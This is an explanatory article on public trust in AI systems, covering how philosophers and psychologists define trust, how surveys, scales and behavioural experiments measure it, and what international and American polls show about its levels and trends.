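# Public trust in AI systems across sectors: how it is built, measured and lost

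## What does it mean to trust an AI system?

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to rely partly on software for something that matters to them, such as their health, savings or safety on the road, because they expect the software and the organisations behind it to perform well and do no harm. Hospitals use AI to look for disease in scans, banks and insurers use it to catch fraud, and carmakers use it in self-driving vehicles. Energy companies and public agencies also use it. Most people affected by these systems did not choose them and cannot inspect them. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and pollsters study trust in AI, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. What people say about an AI system in a survey, how they act when they encounter one, and whether the system deserves their trust are separate matters, but evidence about one is often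 mistaken for evidence about another.

An invented case helps to distinguish them. A woman has a cough that won't clear. Her hospital scans her chest, and a program reads the images and marks anything that looks like a tumour. The hospital bought the program from a company, and a regulator allowed the company to sell it. The patient can ask for a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in scans, to read the images as well, but that will take another two weeks.

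### Willingness to be vulnerable

The usual definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, but a person takes no risk until she acts on her trust. In the model, she weighs her trust against the risk she perceives and acts only if the trust is greater. A patient with one fixed level of trust in an AI program might therefore let it read an X-ray of her sprained wrist but refuse to let it rule out cancer.

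Trust depends on how people judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill at the task. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so most people would give a low rating to a firm that pursued profit at all costs, even if it did so consistently. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most when they know little about the other party.

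Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers only an identifiable other whom the trusting person sees as acting with a will of its own, so a farmer who takes a large risk on the rain when he plants a crop is not trusting the weather. They also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with bad news. Two employees may cooperate smoothly only because a manager would punish either for cheating the other. Researchers who apply the definition to AI have to decide whether a program that reads scans is enough like a colleague to be trusted in this sense, or is more like the weather.

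### From colleagues to machines

The best-known adaptation of this idea from colleagues to machines is *Trust in automation* (2004), in which the engineers John Lee and Katrina See reviewed decades of research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use if nothing gets in the way. Mayer's "willingness" comes after the attitude in this sequence, closer to the intention.

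Lee and See grouped the judgements behind the attitude under three headings from earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, and matched these to the three that Mayer and colleagues had proposed for trust in people.

| Judging a person | Judging a machine | What the patient might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How often does it miss a tumour? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether that suits the situation | How does it get from the image to an answer, and does that work for lungs like mine? |
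| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that | Is it there to find disease, or to save on radiologists? |

The last row, benevolence, fits worst because it means goodwill towards a particular person, and Lee and See accepted that automation has no intentions of its own. They argued that it embodies its designers' intentions. If so, a patient who wonders about the program's purpose is wondering about the intentions of people at a company she has never heard of.

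The headings also explain why trust in a machine can grow in a different order from trust between people, which often starts with observed behaviour and ends in something like faith. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a written account of what an automatic controller was for started with faith, and judged its dependability and predictability only later. The patient starts in much the same way, but she may never reach the later stages. Most of the research in the review concerned people who ran a machine for hours and watched the results, whereas she has only a leaflet. She may not find out for years that the program missed a tumour, and she'll never know that it was right to find nothing. Her trust has to rest on purpose, reputation and the hospital's word, and Lee and See report that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile.

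### Four words for one patient

Suppose the program finds nothing and the patient goes home without asking for the second reading. She is relying on the program, but that is rather weak evidence that she trusts it. Perhaps she couldn't face two more weeks of waiting, or nobody told her that she could ask. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill also affect it. She might also trust the program and still want the radiologist's opinion, because she only has to wait for it.

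When a hospital uses an AI program to detect a patient's tumours, the trustworthiness of the program and the hospital depends on how many tumours the program misses in patients like her and what the hospital does when it discovers a miss. Perceived trustworthiness is the patient's own judgement of how trustworthy they are, which can be too high or too low.

Acceptance means approving of a technology's place in society. The patient may think hospitals are right to use such programs, because other people would otherwise wait months for a result, but still want a person to read her own scan. Her neighbour, who hasn't seen a doctor in ten years, can accept the technology without ever having had to trust or rely on it.

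### Why more trust is not always better

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust when it falls short of them. Overtrust and distrust both do damage. When an automated navigation system failed on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the potential benefit.

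Trusting an AI system can make results worse even when the system is good overall. In a made-up example, a program correctly reads 95 of every 100 images from a hospital's new scanner but only 70 of every 100 from the old one, while a radiologist gets 85 right on either. The example has 200 scans, half from each machine, and treats all mistakes as equally bad.

- A hospital that always follows the program gets 165 right.
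- A hospital that never follows it gets 170 right.
- A hospital that follows it for the new scanner, and the radiologist for the old, gets 180 right.

Complete trust therefore produces worse results here than no trust at all. A publicity campaign that raised everyone's trust in the program might move a hospital from 170 to 165. Reaching 180 requires trust that varies with the situation, a property Lee and See call specificity, and this depends on information about where the program is weak. Lee and See advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They thought a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better if people understood it well enough to know when to overrule it.

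In the talk *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected the common claims that trust has declined, that there should be more of it and that someone ought to rebuild it. More trust is not always better, since the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, which requires judging whether a person or organisation is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. On this view, those who want to be trusted should worry less about opinion polls and give others simple, usable evidence for making that judgement.

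A published miss rate is evidence, but the patient cannot use it without knowing whether the people in the study resembled her, and perhaps who paid for the study. She is more likely to hear about it from her doctor, or to assume that the regulator has checked it, and then she has to judge the doctor and the regulator. Evidence of trustworthiness more often changes whom people have to trust than removes the need for trust. Even if O'Neill is right, undertrust can do harm. If the program finds tumours that radiologists miss, patients who refuse it for no good reason will be worse off.

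### Can a machine betray anyone?

All of this assumes that a person can trust a program, and a number of philosophers think that isn't possible. Much of the argument goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separated trust from mere reliance. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, which makes it possible to be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on his goodwill. People can also keep relying on others after trusting them less. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, the locals may still have to buy food there and count on the security guards to scare poisoners off, even though they trust the shop and the people in it much less than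 before.

The 2019 guidelines from an expert group advising the European Commission treated AI technology itself as something that people could and should trust. Ryan (2020) argued against this in *In AI We Trust*, dividing trust into five components. The trusting person is confident that the other will do something, believes the other competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. She may also feel betrayed if the other fails her, and she expects the other to act from the right motive, either goodwill towards her or a sense of what it owes her. A program that reads scans can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it feels nothing for the patient and nobody can hold it responsible.

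The "rational" account of trust, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour and ignores motives, would allow for trust in AI. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff properly only because he fears the law. They can predict his conduct quite well, but they would be unwise to trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that doctors and patients can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

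What it means to trust an AI system depends partly on how trust is defined. If trust by definition involves the possibility of betrayal, then nobody trusts software, even though people say they do. Viehoff (2023) points to this mismatch between everyday talk of trusting AI and philosophical accounts that model trust on relations between agents. *Keep Trusting* proposes to resolve it by treating trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core, so that "trustworthy AI" can keep a meaning of its own. Donati (2025) also takes a middle position, holding that dealings with autonomous systems involve more than the reliance people place on ordinary objects but less than genuine trust. Surveys and experiments can use a looser definition that doesn't require the system to have good intentions, only that a person is willing to be vulnerable to it because she expects it to perform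 well and do no harm.

Ryan is right to worry that, in practice, talk of trustworthy machines can draw attention away from the people who made and deployed them, whom the public can trust in the full sense. He writes that users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms but trust the company. In the hospital example, if the program misses a tumour of a kind it very rarely misses, the patient has every reason to be disappointed, but nobody has betrayed her. If the hospital knew that the program did badly on images from the old scanner and kept using it on them, the hospital has betrayed its patients.

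Baier analysed trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another with a particular thing. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, however well he meant. A hospital that gives a patient's scan to a company to train its next product, without asking her, may have betrayed her trust in a similar way, even if the AI program never makes a mistake.

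### The system, the hospital and the regulator

But "the people behind the system" include several parties. The patient may or may not trust the program itself, the hospital that uses it, the company that built it, and the regulator that allowed it onto the market. Trust in one can substitute for trust in another. If she thinks the hospital behaves well only because the regulator is watching, then she relies on the hospital without trusting it, as in the example of the sexist employer, and any trust she has is in the regulator. Someone else might not trust regulators but accept the program because the same hospital once treated his mother well.

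Some research suggests that these attitudes may differ within one person. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on more distant factors, such as whether they felt it supported them and treated people fairly. In the studies they reviewed, people's trust in institutions and human nature at large did not reliably predict their trust in a specific person.

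People can give the same answer to a survey question such as "Do you trust AI in healthcare?" for different reasons. One respondent says yes because a health app once gave him good advice, another because she likes her hospital, and a third because he assumes that somebody must have tested the technology. All three count as people who trust AI, but a scandal at the hospital would change the second answer and might not affect the others, while news that the regulator had approved untested products would weaken the third respondent's trust. A fourth respondent says no because she doesn't want a technology company to have her records, though she has no objection to the software's accuracy. Mayer and colleagues thought that any question about trusting someone needs a further one, "trust them to do what?" With AI, respondents also have to decide who "them" is, and surveys seldom record what they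 decided.

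## How is trust in AI measured?

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers either ask people about it or watch what they do. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues matched the available methods to Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. Questionnaires can measure how trustworthy people think a machine is and how willing they are to depend on it. Behaviour shows which risks people actually take, but those choices depend on more than trust.

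### Single survey questions

Most of the percentages reported in the news each come from a single survey question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, on the research site Our World in Data) compared five US surveys from 2026. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap varied a lot.

When the Pew Research Center asked people how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, leaving 11% who gave neither answer. The negative group was nearly six times the size of the positive group in Pew's survey and about one and a half times the size in Quinnipiac's.

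Pew's result would match Quinnipiac's if 25 of the 37 points in the middle moved to the positive side and only 3 to the negative side. Perhaps many people in Pew's middle group do lean towards AI when a pollster makes them choose. But Pew asked about a feeling and Quinnipiac asked for a forecast, and people can dread something they expect to do them good, such as surgery. Quinnipiac also polled people by phone in March, while Pew ran its survey in June. The two results alone can't show how much each difference matters.

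Neither question mentions trust, and both come closer to measuring acceptance. The five surveys are good evidence that American opinion of AI is more negative than positive, but not that 52% of Americans distrust it.

Changes in wording can also distort a trend. When Pew first asked its question, in 2021, about twice as many people were concerned as excited. Pew asked then about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks like recognising speech or pictures. Pew reasonably treats the old and new results as one series, but a little of the change since then may come from dropping this rather harmless-sounding definition.

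Survey results on the worst outcomes vary even more. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% said "very" and 35% said "somewhat". Roser concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. Four months earlier, the pollster Morning Consult had shown people a list of criticisms of AI companies, and only 20% agreed that there was a real risk of the companies' products ending human civilisation, according to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). A change in opinion over the summer probably doesn't explain the whole 53-point gap. People can more easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost anything terrible than endorse a flat statement that a company may end civilisation.

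### Where the pollster draws the line

Morning Consult also asked US adults directly how much they trust AI. In May 2026, 15% said "a lot", 22% "some", 27% "a little" and 36% "not at all". Laughlin combined the last two groups under the headline "Nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI". That is a fair description of their 63% total, but the first three groups, who trust AI at least a little, total 64%, so the same answers would also support a headline that nearly two-thirds trust it.

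The choice of line also affects the trend. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share answering "not at all" rose by 9 points, while the share answering "a lot" fell by only 1.

In surveys that ask how willing people are to rely on AI, the reported level of trust depends on whether "somewhat willing" counts as trust. Suppose that out of 100 people, 10 are completely willing, 15 are mostly willing and 20 are somewhat willing. A pollster who counts all three groups would report that 45% trust AI, but one who leaves out the somewhat willing would report 25%. Someone who is somewhat willing to rely on a chatbot for a recipe may be unwilling to rely on a program for a diagnosis, so "somewhat willing" is weak evidence of trust when the stakes are high.

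Including a "don't know" option can also change the results considerably. Morning Consult regularly asks people whether they trust particular AI brands to do the right thing, and lets them say that they have no opinion. Across nine leading brands in March and April 2026, an average of 25% trusted the brand, 17% distrusted it and 58% had no opinion. More people trusted these brands than distrusted them, although the same report describes widespread distrust. Trusting a brand is not the same as trusting AI in general, but many of the people who told Morning Consult in May that they trust AI "a little" may not have thought about it much.

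### Who answers

All five surveys in Roser's comparison used probability samples, meaning that the pollsters chose at random whom to contact. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers. The other four surveyed members of standing online panels who had been recruited at random, mostly by mail. Each pollster then gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups so that the sample matched the US adult population.

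Random selection lets researchers estimate the error due to chance. Quinnipiac's sample had 1,397 people, and in a simple random sample of that size a percentage would rarely be off by more than about 3 points. Weighting makes the true margin somewhat wider. The margin doesn't include the effects of question wording, which were many times larger in the examples above.

Anyone can join an opt-in panel, usually for a small payment. Roser left out polls of such panels, citing a case in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Weighting can make up for a shortage of old people in a sample, but it does little about respondents who click through the questions without reading them, or about people who like online surveys and also tend to have unusual views of technology.

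Opt-in samples are less of a problem in experiments. Researchers who randomly assign volunteers to see a good or a bad AI system can still learn whether the system's quality affects trust, but the volunteers' average level of trust is weak evidence of the national average. Much academic research on trust in AI uses such volunteers.

### Scales with several items

Answers to a single question depend a lot on how each respondent interprets it. A scale asks people to rate several related statements and averages their ratings, so one odd interpretation matters less. The most widely used scale in research on trust in AI dates from 2000 and was designed for automation in general.

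*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) describes how Jian, Bisantz and colleagues built their trust scale. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words related to trust, and added words of their own. Another 120 students rated how closely the 96 remaining words related to trust or distrust. Finally, participants judged how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers turned the resulting clusters into 12 statements. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and the other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable".

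To get one score, researchers usually reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. This makes sense only if trust and distrust are opposites. Jian and colleagues thought they were, because words rated high for trust were rated low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But that correlation is across words rather than people, so it shows only that the two ideas are opposed in the language. One person can still find a car's autopilot dependable and be wary of it.

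The scale had undergone little testing when it was published. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of such scales credit the original paper with 6 of 13 steps of good practice. The paper did not define trust, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements rather than just the words they were based on. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) later found, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, that the scale skews answers towards the positive end, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Item order is a plausible cause. People who have just decided that a system is not deceptive, underhanded or harmful may rate it more generously when they reach "dependable". This skew matters most when researchers want to know how much people trust a system, and less when they compare two groups who filled in the same form.

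### How researchers validate a scale

A good scale is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is meant to measure. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested Jian's scale for both in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). They showed each of 1,485 US adults two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot said that the sky is brown.

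Trust ratings were much higher for the systems that worked, as they should be if the scale is valid. Answers to the seven trust items were consistent with one another, as were answers to the five distrust items. But a single attitude did not account well for all 12 answers. On one common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum, the one-attitude model scored 0.887. A model with trust and distrust as separate attitudes scored 0.952, though it missed the target on another index. The two attitudes had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but well short of −1. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

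Answers to negatively worded statements often cluster because some respondents misread the statements or tend to agree with whatever they see. The separate distrust score may therefore be partly an effect of wording. Scoring trust and distrust separately is still sound advice, because a single average doesn't show when someone both relies on a system and is suspicious of it.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) evaluate the scale more favourably in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly, filled in the scale and then said whether they would follow the system's recommendations. Together with a few other factors, trust scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version for studies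 that need to measure trust repeatedly without tiring participants. But the participants stated their intentions about an imaginary product just after rating their trust in it, and two answers on the same form are much more likely to agree than an answer and an action.

### A scale for generative AI

The older scale does not cover conversation or whether a system can back up its claims. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure trust in tools that write and talk. The researchers tested 14 statements on 127 people and refined them with the help of 68 interviews at a high school. They then surveyed 934 people. They used the first 455 responses to find out which statements clustered, and dropped four that did not separate clearly. They checked the pattern on the remaining 479 responses to guard against relying on a fluke in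 the first sample.

Ten statements remained, in three groups. Instrumental trust is about whether generative AI tools are capable and consistent. Relational trust is about whether they seem caring and socially competent, and includes the statement "Generative AI tools care about my well-being and health". The three statements on transparency-grounded trust all begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and then mention explanations or sources. A three-group model fitted the answers far better than a one-group model.

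The transparency statements, however, can make the overall score misleading, because it is the average of all three groups of statements. Two people might both rate the tools 2 out of 5 for capability and for care. One would trust them more if they gave sources, and answers 5 to each of the conditional transparency statements. The other wouldn't trust them whatever they explained, and answers 1. The first person scores 3.0 overall and the second about 1.7, although neither has much trust in the tools as they are now. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording may work differently from the rest. Their data also suggest this, since people with high transparency scores used AI less often once the other two kinds of trust were taken into account.

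The statistics show that answers to these statements are correlated, but this does not establish that the statements measure trust. The sample also limits what can be concluded about public trust from the scale, because respondents had a mean age of 29, two-thirds had a degree, and the researchers excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. The final ten statements omit some worries raised in the interviews, such as privacy and the use of artists' work without permission. One interviewee gave the latter as the reason for distrusting AI altogether.

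Some researchers hope to get around the faults of questionnaires by measuring the body. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded eye movements, heart activity and skin responses while 40 people read health information. A model using these measurements predicted with 73% accuracy whether a reader would report high or low trust. But the model learned to predict questionnaire answers, so even a perfect prediction would be wrong about a person's trust if their answer was wrong.

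### Weight of advice

Behavioural experiments avoid the word "trust" altogether. In a common design, a participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far she moved, as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who changed her guess from 143 to 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.45. This measure ranges from 0 if she ignores the advice to 1 if she adopts it completely.

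Half of the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average estimate of other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged people's guesses. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.45 when it was described as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was described as coming from people. A typical participant who began at 143 would have raised their estimate to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether a stranger would find someone attractive (0.38 against 0.26).

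Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice. They had in mind algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgement even when an algorithm's is at least as accurate. The best-known evidence for it comes from experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people were less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen no mistakes chose the algorithm more often than not, a detail that many later papers left out.

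The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result. The stakes were also low, at most a small bonus or a chance of winning $10, and nobody was seriously vulnerable. The experiments are good evidence against a general dislike of advice from machines, but much weaker evidence about whether someone would let a machine decide on her mortgage.

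Weight of advice also has quirks. The formula divides by zero if the first estimate equals the advice, and if the two are a pound apart, a one-pound move towards the advice counts as complete acceptance. Some people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers usually reset those values to 0 or 1. More importantly, a high weight is good only if the advice is good. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so moving towards 163 was wise, and even the people who believed in the algorithm moved less than halfway. If the advice had been 263 pounds, a weight of 0.45 would have shown too much trust in it.

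### Accepting good advice and refusing bad

Researchers often want to know whether people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Counting how often people agree with the AI does not measure this, since they may have had the same answer before they saw the advice.

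*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) scores reliance in cases where the person and the AI start with different answers and one of them is right. If the AI is right, switching to its answer counts as correct reliance, and sticking with the original mistake counts as underreliance. If the AI is wrong, the person can keep the correct answer or switch to the wrong one, which counts as overreliance. For example, two trainee radiologists might each disagree with a program about 40 scans that must be labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". If the program is right about 30 of the scans and wrong about 10, each trainee can underrely on it in up to 30 cases and overrely on it in up to 10.

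| | Switches when the program is right (30 scans) | Switches when the program is wrong (10 scans) | Correct final answers (40 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24 | 8 | 26 |
| Ben | 30 | 2 | 38 |

Both trainees switch 32 times out of 40, so a measure that counts only switches gives them the same score, 80%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two further rates that distinguish them. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice a person accepts, which is 80% for Anna and 100% for Ben. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice they reject, which is 20% for Anna and 80% for Ben. Anna would have done better by always following the program, with 30 correct answers.

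*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) notes that when people estimate numbers, accepting wrong advice can still help if the advice is closer to the correct answer than their first guess.

A person can also act sensibly and still get a low score. If Anna can't tell the program's good advice from its bad, her best policy is to follow it every time, but that would give her a self-reliance of zero. The method also needs a known right answer and a first opinion formed before the advice arrives. Studies of radiologists can provide both, but patients, bank customers and passengers rarely form a first opinion of their own, so researchers can't calculate these rates for most of the public.

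### Records of real use

Companies and public agencies can count what people do when the stakes are real, such as how many take a ride with Waymo, the driverless taxi company, or how often doctors overrule a program. These counts aren't distorted by people answering politely or judging imaginary products, but they don't show why people acted as they did. Lai and colleagues list several reasons for using a technology that have little to do with trust, including convenience, an employer's orders, the cost of switching and the lack of an alternative. A count of patients whose scans went through an AI program mostly reflects the hospital's decision to buy it. To learn about trust from such a count, one needs to know how many patients could have refused and how many of those knew they could.

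Use can rise while trust falls. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Morning Consult calculates net trust in a brand by subtracting the percentage of people who distrust it from the percentage who trust it. Its average for ten AI brands fell from a peak of about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 by April 2026. The usage figure also comes from a survey, not from the chatbot companies' logs.

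Trust may still affect use. Among the Chinese respondents to Lai and colleagues' survey, people with higher trust scores used AI more often. Both patterns can hold at once if chatbots become more useful to everybody, or if the people who lose trust are mostly ones who never used them. Researchers can't tell which happened from separate national averages and would have to follow the same people over time.

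The stakes probably explain part of the gap too. One person whom Lai and colleagues interviewed used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. A usage log would record both as use, though only the first is reliance in any strong sense. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a bad draft poses so little risk that even a little trust outweighs it. Widespread use of chatbots for recipes would therefore be poor evidence that the public is ready to take medical advice from them.

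### Who pays for the survey

Many trust surveys come from firms that sell services related to trust. The consultancy KPMG, which backs a large international survey led by researchers at the University of Melbourne, offers clients assurance for their AI systems. Edelman, which publishes an annual survey of trust in institutions, is a public relations firm. Morning Consult advertises its brand-tracking service in its report and warns that "Consumer distrust poses a growing threat to the AI industry". Whether or not the public trusts AI, firms like these do better if executives believe that trust is valuable, that it is easily lost and that the right supplier can improve it.

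An interest of this kind does not prove that a survey is bad. Morning Consult's finding that Americans are wary of AI agrees with the five probability surveys, all run by other organizations. The interest is more likely to affect which questions a firm asks, where it draws the line between trust and distrust, and what it recommends. People asked whether they would trust AI more if independent experts checked it will nearly always say yes, because agreeing commits them to nothing. They might not behave any differently, and a company that sells such checks has little reason to find out. Readers can partly guard against this influence if the firm publishes its exact questions and all the answers. Morning Consult did so for its question about trust in AI, so anyone can group the answers differently and get 64% who trust AI at least a little.

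## How much do people trust AI, and is trust rising or falling?

In the largest international survey of the subject, a little under half of people said they were willing to trust AI. Trust fell between 2022 and 2024 in most of the countries where researchers asked the same questions twice. Americans have probably become a little more distrustful since then, though most recent polls measure something other than trust.

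### Forty-seven countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is a KPMG-backed survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, with just over 1,000 in each country. It ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. The researchers recruited people from online research panels and matched them to national figures for age, gender and region. They define trust much as Mayer and colleagues do, as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, either by relying on its output or by giving it personal information.

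Of the people surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The 54% described as "wary" in the report's summary includes the 19% who were neither, and the 46% includes people who were only "somewhat willing". On the seven-point scale, the average answer for AI in general was about 4, the midpoint.

More people considered AI systems trustworthy (58%) than were willing to trust them (46%). They had more confidence in AI's technical ability to give accurate output and a helpful service (65%) than in its safety and ethics, including security, fairness and respect for privacy (52%). In Finland, half said that AI provides a helpful service, but only a third said that it is safe and secure to use. Across all countries, 72% accepted the use of AI at least moderately, though only 33% did so highly or completely. A journalist could report 46%, 58% or 72% from the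 same survey as the level of trust, but only the 46% figure measures willingness to trust.

### Trust in different uses

Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of AI to answer questions about.

| Kind of AI | Willing to trust | Neither | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
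| Hiring and promotion | 42% | 19% | 39% |

People were randomly assigned which kind of AI to answer about, so the healthcare group was not unusually trusting to begin with. Each group had roughly 12,000 people, which makes healthcare's 7-point lead over AI in general much too large to be due to chance. Healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this is because people can see the direct benefit of a better diagnosis and generally trust doctors.

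The descriptions people read before answering may also have helped healthcare AI. They said that it is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease" and that doctors use it to inform their decisions. The description of hiring AI mentioned that it predicts which employees are likely to quit. I expect this wording had some effect, but healthcare also leads in research that didn't use these descriptions.

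Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a 2024 Pew survey in which 44% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. The next highest of the ten areas the survey covered was school education, at 24%.

The overall figure of 46% is an average across the four uses, so it depends on which uses the researchers asked about. The figure was 52% for healthcare and 42% for hiring.

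### The fall after 2022

The same team had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw AI as trustworthy had fallen from 63% to 56%. The share who felt worried about AI had risen from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most of all in Japan, from 43% to 21%.

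These were separate samples, so we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds. A 9-point fall could mean that 9 people in every 100 lost trust and nobody gained any, or that 20 lost it and 11 gained it. A small change in who joins online panels could also explain part of the fall. The fall looks smaller as an average than as a percentage. The mean answer dropped from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, as you would expect if many people moved from "somewhat willing" to the middle.

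Gillespie and colleagues think that using AI made people more aware of its limitations, such as its tendency to make things up, and so more careful about relying on it. If they are right, some of the lost trust was overtrust, and losing it was healthy. But the survey didn't test whether people's trust matched how well the systems worked. What people meant by "AI" probably changed as well, since few of the 2022 respondents had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

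The polling company Ipsos has asked about AI every year since 2022, and its results are more positive. According to Stanford HAI, the share of people who agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. Gillespie and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In Brazil, the share who thought so fell from 71% to 44%.

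Timing explains some of the disagreement, because more than half of the rise in the Ipsos figures came after 2024. Ipsos also changed its list of countries, though the figures rose within individual countries too, including by 12 points in Germany. The questions also differ. Someone can think that a translation app has more benefits than drawbacks but that AI as a whole is too risky.

The two series agree on worry. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, with nearly all of the rise coming by 2023. Trust that companies using AI will protect personal data barely changed after that, going from 50% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. Opinion may therefore have shifted mostly in ChatGPT's first year. If so, the fall that Gillespie and colleagues measured was more a one-time drop than a continuing decline.

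### American opinion in 2026

The most recent polls are mainly American. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 result, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. These questions don't measure trust, but the share of people who told Morning Consult they don't trust AI at all also rose, by 9 points.

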